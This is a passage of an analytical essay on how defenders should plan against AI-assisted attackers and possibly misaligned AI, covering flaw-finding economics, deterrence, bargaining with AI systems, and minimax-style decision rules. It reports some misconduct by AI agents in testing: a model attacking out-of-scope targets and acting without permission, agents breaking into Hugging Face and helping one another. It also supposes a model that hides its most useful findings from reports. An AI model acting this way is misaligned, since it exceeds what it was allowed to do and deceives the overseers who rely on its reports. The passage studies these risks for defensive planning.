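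In its account of the preparations for Astra's release, OpenAI now says that the model could cause severe harm through hacking, and that it has to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI judges that the model's own behaviour has improved. In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, it reports that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra is less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls when it works on a computer.

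AISI's September result suggests the opposite, since Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in its simulation about 4.6 times as often as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, notes that the system card itself describes independent tests with similar attacks. In some of those tests, Astra asked for permission and went ahead without receiving it.

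Both results can be right, because they concern different tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol does something seriously wrong in one in 10,000 ordinary tasks and Astra in one in 20,000, and that their rates in hard hacking tasks are AISI's, 6.3 per cent for Sol and 29.2 per cent for Astra. Astra then does less wrong overall only if fewer than about one task in 4,600 is a hard hacking task. A company might reasonably prefer Astra to Sol for ordinary programming, but should expect more trouble from it when testing hacking skill. Astra's lower rate in ordinary tasks is less certain than its higher rate in hacking tasks, because OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of tests limits what its alignment results can show.

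## Whether defenders can search, deter and bargain in return

A company worried about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face can run similar agents against its own systems and fix the flaws they find. It can also try to deter or confuse an opponent, or offer a deal the opponent would prefer to fighting. The owners of a river wall can also search it for weak stretches, but they can't deter a river or bargain with it.

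### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. If neither side's finds depend on the other's, the defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the attacker's flaws, so the attacker can expect

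*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. With 1,000 flaws, an attacker and a defender who each find 100 leave the attacker with 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, he has 250. If each finds 900 he is back to 90, and if both find everything he has none. Extra investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasion, where a thinly held front has gaps that close once it is fully held. They listed four conditions that together produce the pattern. Full protection of any one point must defeat an attack there, and enough spending must fully protect every point. At some lower level of spending, at least one point must remain exposed. Finally, the attacker must fail overall if every attack fails, and gain something if any attack succeeds.

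Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another long before they fill the sky around a ship. If two interceptors are fired at each missile and each has a 70 per cent chance of hitting it, 9 per cent of the missiles get through. That is 9 missiles out of 100 but 90 out of 1,000, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow.

An opponent who needs only one flaw also remains dangerous well past the halfway point. In the example with 1,000 flaws, each side has to find 999 before the attacker can expect fewer than one zero-day. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time. In the defender's favour, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws. If both sides used identical tools and the defender went first, the attacker would find nothing new.

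### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws.

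Repair has been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6 per cent (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs, or 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates it reported about 21 flaws a day, and the volunteers and companies who maintain the software repaired about three.

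Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they instead repair only a share *r* of those flaws, and each side finds *x* of the *N* flaws that exist, the attacker can expect *x* × (1 − *rx*/*N*) usable flaws. This number rises until *x* reaches *N*/(2*r*). When *r* is below a half, *N*/(2*r*) is greater than *N*, so more searching by both sides never starts to favour the defender.

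| Flaws each side finds, out of 1,000 | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 | 803 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 880 |

The true share is probably higher than 12 per cent. Many of the reports are recent, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. IT-Online's *IBM, Red Hat patch old open source vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. KIberblick, which runs a small flaw-finding service, says that projects have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported, and attributes this to checking each flaw before reporting it. All these companies have an interest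 in good results. If *r* were 0.8 everywhere, the balance would turn in defenders' favour once each side had found 625 of the 1,000 flaws, though 200 would remain usable at the end.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger lists 37,966 findings but marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than two months earlier. KIberblick explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a project has published a repair, whether or not the project replied to the report, and notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Schneier had complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to judge the data.

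Human checking limits how fast defenders can work. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they examined, but they examined only about a sixth of the total. Projects that asked for faster reports received nearly 5,000 that no human had reviewed. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Some reported flaws that remain unrepaired therefore need no repair. An attacker's search also produces false leads, but the attacker can test each lead privately and needs only one that works.

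So far, attackers seem to have used few of these discoveries. Of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that hackers have exploited. Its count of duplicate findings rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which it takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. If so, the tools' results overlap as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, but the overlap helps defenders only if they fix a flaw before an attacker finds it.

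### How long defenders have

Anthropic describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. Companies then have to install the patch, and according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, many take 30 to 60 days to do so for critical flaws. The editorial also cites a study which found that companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that hackers were known to be exploiting. If a project releases its patch on the ninetieth day, many of its users are still exposed four to five months after the discovery.

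Attackers' tools are improving on a similar timescale. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend too. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network that it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours to get through. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the models started with access to it, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform against well-defended companies.

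Most criminals cannot freely use the best models, because developers monitor their use and block dangerous requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the current gap means that open models can handle tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long as the leaders can.

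AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. It can take four to five months from the discovery of a flaw to its repair on a company's own computers, about as long as the gap. A defender who uses the best model on the day of its release may therefore just finish repairs before criminals have a comparable model, but one who waits, or whose suppliers never publish a repair, will not. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models on hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported.

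Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. If losses follow the power law used earlier, with an index of 1.5, an opponent whose search costs fall by nearly half will examine more than six times as many attacks.

Finding and repairing flaws protects against both people who misuse AI and misaligned AI, because neither can exploit a repaired flaw. A developer also has an advantage against its own models, since it can run a model against its defences first and will tend to find the flaws that model would find later. But a misaligned model might not report every flaw. If it found 1,000, reported 990 and withheld the ten most useful, the repair record would still look excellent. Developers can reduce this danger by searching with several unrelated models and by planting known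 flaws to see whether a model reports them.

### Why biology is harder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. Power and water companies may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they can't interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. In biology, defenders have to develop, make and deliver a treatment while the disease spreads, and many viruses still have no cure.

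Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why the balance may never turn in defenders' favour. A software company can copy a fix to a million machines for almost nothing, but each person vaccinated needs a dose that someone has to make and deliver. Defenders also can't cover every line of attack, because they can't prepare a vaccine for every pathogen someone might design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases double every week and a vaccine takes 100 days to develop. One case would become about 20,000 before the first dose was ready, and the vaccine would still have to be made in quantity. Defences that work against any pathogen, such as clean indoor air and protective masks, come closer to meeting the conditions because nobody has to identify the pathogen first.

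### Threats, decoys and doubt

An attacker acts on what he believes, so a defender can reduce the danger by changing those beliefs. Brown and Cox recommended spending money to make attacks look less valuable to attackers as well as less likely to succeed, for instance by revealing credible information about countermeasures. They noted that deterrence has no place in the analysis of accidents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has an even chance of stealing £100,000. He thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of being arrested, and he would pay £200,000 to avoid arrest. On average, the attempt is worth £50,000 to him and the risk of arrest costs him £40,000, so he tries it. If he comes to believe that the chance of arrest is 30 per cent, the risk costs him £60,000 and he does not try, even though the locks have not changed.

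Concealment can also make searching dangerous. If 20 of a company's 100 computers are decoys that raise an alarm when anyone touches them, an intruder who tries ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of setting one off. This danger changes the earlier calculation, in which uncertainty about search effort made the tail of losses fatter. If every attack an opponent examines has a 1 per cent chance of exposing him, and exposure ends the search, he can examine only about 100 on average. Because that average is finite, the tail keeps its original index. The protection disappears if he can search on his own computer, as he can with software he has downloaded.

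Deterrence works best against human misusers, because they fear prison. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may weaken that fear by making attacks harder to trace. A threat to a misaligned AI works only if the system values something the defender can take away. A system that expects to be retrained whatever it does has little to lose, and some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Leaving a system unsure which checks it faces can also backfire. Those agents attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed there was a second check. Alarms are more dependable than threats because they catch even a system that doesn't fear them, provided that the staff who receive the alert stop the system.

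### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring governments from trying to dominate others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. A state that tries to dominate should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first by spying and secretly degrading the training, then by open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they recommend agreeing in advance what each step of escalation means, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site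 complies.

The threat of sabotage depends on rivals detecting a project, daring to act and succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs 20, has a 30 per cent chance of success and would be worth 100 to the government that succeeds. Without sabotage its expected value is 30, so it goes ahead. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance at each of the three steps, they stop it about half the time. Its expected value falls to about 15, less than it costs, and a rational government gives it up. If the chance at each step is 60 per cent, rivals stop it only about a fifth of the time. Its expected value is then 23.5, so it goes ahead.

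Critics doubt these links. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that progress in AI is hard to observe, unlike a nuclear launch, and that attackers couldn't be confident of destroying a project spread over many sites. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears misaligned AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line rivals are supposed to enforce is too unclear and may come too late. The scheme also requires a government to strike first against what may be an ordinary commercial project, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack after it happens. A government that fears sabotage may hide its work or rush it, which would make a loss of control more likely.

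Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their scheme requires rational opponents. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they instead recommend limiting access by tracking AI chips and guarding the files that contain advanced models. The scheme might delay a misaligned AI by deterring the government that would have built it, but it cannot constrain the system once it exists.

### Making peace worth more than conflict

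The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a bargain with the AI systems themselves in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and capable misaligned systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems the basic economic rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Many small trades would then give both sides more to gain from peace than from war. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little alone.

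This example uses invented numbers to show how trade changes the choice. Each side values the first year of trade at 1 and each later year at 90 per cent of the year before, so endless trade is worth 10 to each side.

| One side's choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 13 | 0 |
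| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Each side always does better by attacking if the two don't trade. Trade makes peace the better choice for a side even if it thinks the other is only about 11 per cent likely to keep the peace. War remains possible, because a side that is sure the other will attack still does better by attacking.

The bargain fails if the system expects too much from victory or too little from future trade. If the system could run the economy without people, making an attack worth 20, it would attack. Economists may answer that even a system that does everything better than people gains by leaving some work to them, since its computing time is limited, but this does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that the system would not prefer to use their land and electricity itself. A system that expects its developer to replace it after two years would get only 1.9 from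 trade, so peace would be worth 4.9 to it, slightly less than an attack.

Bargaining with AI systems could do harm even if it succeeded. Systems that own property and work without rest might gradually become richer than people, and the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe would then happen peacefully and legally. Paying systems because they are dangerous could also reward them for seeming dangerous, much as paying ransoms encourages kidnappers.

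Giving AI systems legal rights would not stop a person from misusing one. People already have such rights, and most of them find work more attractive than crime. Companies also pay hackers who report flaws instead of exploiting them. Such payments can win over someone who wants money, but would not have tempted Aum Shinrikyo. A developer could offer its agents a similar bargain without changing the law. OpenAI's agents mainly discussed tasks that no model had solved, so giving credit for an accurate report that a task is impossible might have offered them a permitted way to score. This might not have been enough, because their training had sometimes rewarded breaking the rules.

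For bargaining to work, a misaligned system would have to believe its developer's offers, but the developer controls nearly everything it sees. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and decoys depend on deceiving an intruder. A system that has learned to expect such deception may mistake a genuine offer for another test. Developers who want to use both deception and bargaining would need a way to mark genuine offers that they never use in a test, and would have to honour those offers even when breaking them looked more advantageous.

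## Which decision rule the difference supports

A defender who searches for flaws, deters attackers and bargains with them still has to divide a limited budget without knowing what will happen. The simplest rule is to multiply each loss by a fixed probability and choose the plan with the lowest total, but the defender has to know those probabilities and be sure that the plan will not change them. If an opponent will respond to the plan, the defender can instead work out the opponent's best response, which requires knowing what the opponent wants, what they can do and how much of the defence they can see. The minimax rule chooses the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. It requires a complete list of possible events and the loss from each one under each plan, but not probabilities or the opponent's aims.

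Minimax regret uses the same list but measures losses differently. A plan's regret for a given event is its loss minus the smallest loss possible for a defender who knew about the event in advance. The defender chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Robust optimization, the method Brown and Cox recommended for their two ports, minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions. It becomes ordinary expected value when the set contains a single distribution, and minimax when it contains every possible one.

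The three-site example shows how much the choice of rule matters. An attack causes a loss of 100 at site A, 60 at B or 50 at C, and the defender has 60 units to spend. To apply robust optimization, suppose the defender believes that the chance of facing an opponent who wants to do the most harm is between 10 and 30 per cent, and that otherwise a strike will hit a site at random.

| Rule | Loss at A, B, C | Average loss | Worst loss |
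|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with each site equally likely | 70, 0, 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Expected value against an opponent who wants the greatest loss | 48, 48, 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Minimax | 48, 48, 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Minimax regret | 72, 32, 32 | 45.3 | 72 |
| Robust optimization | 50, 40, 50 | 46.7 | 50 |

Minimax regret gives the worst protection against the opponent. Spending the whole budget at A would still leave a loss of 40 there, so those 40 units do not count as regret, but the opponent still inflicts the full 72. The plan it selects also depends on how the defender lists the possibilities. A defender who used the same rule but listed "chance" and "an opponent" instead of the three sites would choose a plan with a worst loss of 53.5.

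The rule is more useful for an inert hazard when experts disagree about the right model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) built 100 climate-economy models from published parts, found the best policy for each, and measured every policy's regret in all 100. This required probabilities for uncertain quantities within each model, but not for the models themselves. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the best policy for someone who treats all the models as equally likely. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

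The largest regrets came mostly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, so the result depends heavily on whether those models belong on the list. But the climate cannot respond to people's preparations by following the model they prepared for least.

### Savage's ladder

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A man who maximizes his expected gain will use the ladder if he thinks the chance of a defect is below about 18 per cent. A man who follows the minimax rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss, will replace it.

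Savage objected that no inspection would change the minimax choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test passes every sound ladder and only one defective ladder in a hundred. If the man uses the ladder only when it passes, he will lose 1.09 on average when the ladder is defective. That is more than the 1 he would certainly lose by throwing it away, so minimax still requires him to throw it away without looking at the result. Savage called this version of the rule "utterly untenable for statistics".

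People often object that minimax assumes a malevolent nature. Savage had heard this objection, but he thought the critics were confusing minimax with minimax regret, which he considered more defensible. Under minimax regret, the test does matter. Throwing away a sound ladder causes a regret of 2, while using the ladder only if it passes the test causes a regret of at most 0.09.

Suppose that an enemy has watched the man inspect ladders and has sawn through a rung where he never checks. The test can't detect this sabotage, because every sabotaged ladder will pass. If the man thinks sabotage likely enough, he should throw the ladder away whatever the test shows. Carlsmith's worry about an AI system that recognises its tests has the same structure. It can be sensible to ignore the result of a good test when someone has designed the fault around it, though this would be absurd if the fault came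 from wear.

Minimax also has a justification that applies against a true opponent but not against nature. In a zero-sum contest where both sides can randomize, the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest the opponent can guarantee to inflict. Neither can expect to do better against a competent rival, which was von Neumann's argument for the rule.

The argument for minimax fails if the opponent's gain is not the defender's loss. For example, an opponent who cares only about site B would inflict a loss of 48 on a defender who had followed minimax, but none on one who had prepared for random strikes.

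### The imaginary opponent in climate economics

Climate economists have for years used an imaginary opponent to choose policies. The idea comes from robust control, an engineering method that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted. A planner who suspects that a model of the economy is wrong wants a policy that also works well under similar models. The planner therefore imagines a malevolent player who sees the policy and then picks the most harmful version of the model. A penalty that grows with the distance between that version and the original keeps the player from choosing an absurd one.

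Li, Narajabad and Temzelides (2016), in *Robust dynamic energy use and climate change*, applied this method to carbon taxes. The malevolent player chooses how much damage each unit of carbon in the air does. In the simplest version of the model, he raises the average damage by a factor of

1/(1 − *S*/*B*),

where *S* is the amount of carbon in the air above the level before industry. *B* is a threshold that falls as the planner worries more about errors in the model. If *S* is half of *B*, the player doubles the average damage, and if it is nine tenths of *B*, he multiplies it by ten. When *S* reaches *B*, the expected loss becomes infinite and no policy can protect against him.

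The same factor applies to the carbon price. In the model that Li and his co-authors extended, the best tax on a tonne of carbon is a constant share of the economy's output, however much carbon is already in the air. With the malevolent player, the tax rises with the concentration. If the concentration stayed at half the threshold, the tax would be twice as high as without him, and at three quarters it would be four times as high. Over 200 years, the carbon above the pre-industrial level reaches about 600 billion tonnes if the planner trusts the model, and stays well below 300 billion if the planner distrusts it. Under a planner who distrusts it, coal use falls instead of rising, but oil and gas use is only slightly delayed, because their supply is limited and people eventually burn nearly all of it either way.

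Economists still use versions of the method. In *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?* (2023), Barnett, Brock and colleagues adjust their probabilities for possible errors in the model before valuing clean-energy research. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) again includes a malevolent player. According to *Temperature targets*, this kind of uncertainty calls for stronger action now, and weaker action later, than ordinary risk does.

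The modeller's penalty limits how strong the imaginary opponent can be, and that penalty reflects the planner's caution. A real opponent's strength depends on skill, money and time, which defenders can investigate and sometimes reduce. The modeller also defines the imaginary opponent as wanting the exact reverse of what the planner wants, while a real one may want something else, such as jewels or a high test score.

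Li and his co-authors also found that, under their simplest assumptions, the result is the same whether the planner or the malevolent player moves first. With a real attacker, the order usually matters, because he may see the defences before he acts. The planner can also loosen or tighten the penalty as evidence about the climate accumulates. A real opponent can tamper with that evidence, and a planner who treats him as an error in a model will not expect the tampering.

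### When the defender may face either

A defender often doesn't know whether there is an opponent. If *q* is the chance of facing one in the three-site example, the plan for random strikes has an expected loss of 40 + 30*q*. The plan for an opponent has an expected loss of 48 whether or not there is one, so it is the better plan when *q* is more than about 27 per cent.

The same calculation works for any choice between a plan that prepares for an opponent and one that does not. Here, preparing adds 8 to the defender's losses if there is no opponent and reduces them by 22 if there is one, so the two plans have equal expected losses when the chance of an opponent is 8/(8 + 22), or about 27 per cent. If the reduction were ten times the increase, the defender should prepare whenever that chance exceeded about 9 per cent.

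A defender who can estimate *q* can also choose a compromise, such as spending 50 units at A and 10 at B, which leaves losses of 50, 40 and 50 at A, B and C. This is the best plan when *q* is between 25 and 40 per cent. But it improves on the better of the other two plans by less than half a unit, so a rough estimate of *q* is nearly as useful as an exact one.

In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) modelled how to divide a $675 million defence budget among 47 American urban areas, using estimates of property losses from terrorism. A strategic attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the greatest expected loss, while a non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities. In one case, a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago, and defence spending is not very effective.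 A government that expects this attacker spends its whole budget on those two cities, which reduces the expected loss at each to about $7.5 million. A strategic attacker would then strike undefended San Francisco and cause a loss of $57 million.

If the government prepares for a strategic attacker instead, it spreads the money over six cities and loses about $21 million to either type of attacker. This plan is better if the chance that the attacker is strategic exceeds 27 per cent, which matches the three-site example only by coincidence. The 27 per cent figure was the highest break-even chance in Shan and Zhuang's main results, so a government had to be at least 73 per cent sure that the attacker would ignore its defences before planning for fixed odds became the better choice. When they varied the budget, the required certainty never fell below 58 per cent, although they acknowledged that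 it could fall below half in extreme cases.

Knowing the exact odds helped little. When the two types were equally likely, the best compromise reduced the expected loss by only about 2 per cent compared with the plan for a strategic attacker.

These results favour planning for an opponent partly because Shan and Zhuang assumed that the strategic attacker values every city exactly as the government does, which makes the contest zero-sum. An attacker with milder or stranger aims would do less damage to a government that had prepared for fixed odds, so the break-even chance would be higher. However, they also assumed that the government knows the non-strategic attacker's odds, which makes planning for him look better than it would be in practice.

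For AI, the chance of facing an opponent depends on the setting. A company whose chatbot answers questions about train times may reasonably plan for ordinary errors. A company that gives hundreds of agents hacking tools and tasks they may be unable to solve should plan for an opponent, even if it thinks each agent will probably behave.

### What worst-case rules cost

A defender who judges every plan by its worst case may neglect ordinary harms. Savage discussed an example by the statistician Herman Rubin in which someone estimates what share of a large population has some property, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of the error. Most people would use the share they find in a random sample. The minimax estimate, which has the smallest worst-case expected penalty, moves that figure slightly towards one half, because the sample is least reliable when the true share is one half. With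 a sample of 100,000, this reduces the expected penalty by about 0.6 per cent if the true share is exactly one half, but raises it by 55 per cent if the true share is 80 per cent. An opponent who controlled the true share might set it at one half, but nobody controls it in this example.

Worst-case reasoning can also leave people unable to decide. Suppose a company has an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. If it gives the model to defenders, criminals may steal it and shut down hospitals. If it withholds the model, criminals may find the same flaws with another model and do the same. The worst cases are equally bad, so minimax gives the company no reason to prefer either choice. People who reject any option that could lead to catastrophe would have to reject both, although the company has to choose one.

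Even vague probabilities can break the tie. If the company puts the chance of such an attack at 1 to 3 per cent with the model shared and 2 to 10 per cent without, robust optimization favours sharing it. Wider ranges could give the same answer, but not if both run from 0 to 100 per cent.

Minimax regret avoids part of the problem, because an event that no plan can prevent adds no regret. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change which plan the rule selects. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage compared the behavior to that of a customer who, on learning that the butcher has geese, takes a duck instead of a chicken.

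Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender who minimizes the largest regret can buy an alarm or a fence. With the alarm, a burglary causes a loss of 10 and a fire a loss of 4. With the fence, a burglary causes a loss of 6 and a fire a loss of 9. The largest regret is 4 for the alarm and 5 for the fence, so the defender buys the alarm. A salesman then offers a guard dog, which would prevent any loss from burglary but lead to a loss of 20 from a fire. The largest regret is now 10 for the alarm, 6 for the fence and 16 for the dog, so the defender buys the fence. A salesman who knew the defender's rule could therefore sell the fence by offering the dog as well.

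Savage also considered using minimax regret for a group whose members disagree about probabilities. The group would choose the plan under which no member expects to lose much compared with the plan that member prefers. He saw that one person's extreme opinion would count as much as a thousand people's moderate one, and that members might lie about their probabilities to get their way.

### Anyone can claim enormous stakes

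People who maximize expected value can be exploited with a simpler trick. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness justifies living as if God exists. In a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal doubts the promise, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until it outweighs the doubt.

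The formula behind Weitzman's numerical example has the same weakness. It depends only on the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the value of what people would lose. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy something worth a trillion times a year's consumption unless people pay him, and they think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. The product is 1,000, so the formula justifies giving up 99.9 per cent of consumption. If they think him a thousand times less credible, he can add three zeros to the threat to keep the product the same. Unlike a river, he can choose the threat that works best against the way his victims make decisions.

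The case for acting on climate change does not depend on such extreme numbers. The economist Rick van der Ploeg (2017) presented a "climate wager". If mainstream climate science is right, pricing carbon brings a gain worth 17 per cent of a year's world output, while not pricing it brings nothing. If those who deny the science are right, the gains are 34 per cent with the price and 41 per cent without it. Minimax favours the price because the worst outcome is a gain of 17 per cent with it and nothing without it. Minimax regret also favours the price because the largest regret is 7 percentage points with it and 17 without it. Expected value favours the price unless the chance that the deniers are right exceeds about 70 per cent.

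One reply to Pascal's mugger is to limit how much any outcome can matter, as Weitzman did by making the value of civilisation finite. The mugger then can't raise the stakes indefinitely, but a high limit could still justify meeting very large demands, and people disagree about where to set it.

Another option is to lower the probability as the claimed stakes rise. A liar can name any number, so a larger number is no evidence that he is telling the truth. The economist Robin Hanson also suggested that, because very few of the people affected by a decision with vast effects can be the one who makes it, anyone should doubt a claim to be in that position. If people think the chance that a threat is real is never more than 1 per cent divided by its size, the formula never justifies giving up more than about 1 per cent of consumption. But the same adjustment would make people slow to believe that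 they had found a real danger to everyone, however good the evidence.

Some people would ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. A person who did this every time would ignore a thousand separate dangers of just under one in a million each, although their combined probability is almost one in a thousand. Savage objected to a similar proposal, to disregard small losses of income, because nobody could say exactly where the cut-off should be and because small losses add up.

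Victims can also consider what would happen if they were known to pay. Someone who gives £100 to every stranger who makes a large enough threat will soon receive many more threats, so the policy of paying does badly even if a single payment seems worthwhile. This reply works only because muggers respond to incentives. It does not apply to asteroids, because refusing to pay for a defence against them does not reduce their number.

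Some arguments about AI resemble the mugging much more than others. The claim that a one-in-a-billion chance of losing trillions of future lives should outweigh every present concern relies on the mugger's arithmetic, even if it is sincere. That objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent, although the estimate may be wrong. People who warn about AI may gain funding or influence if others believe them, and companies that play down the danger may gain customers. A defender therefore has most reason to rely on evidence that neither side could produce by naming a number, such as a record of what agents did when a defence blocked them.
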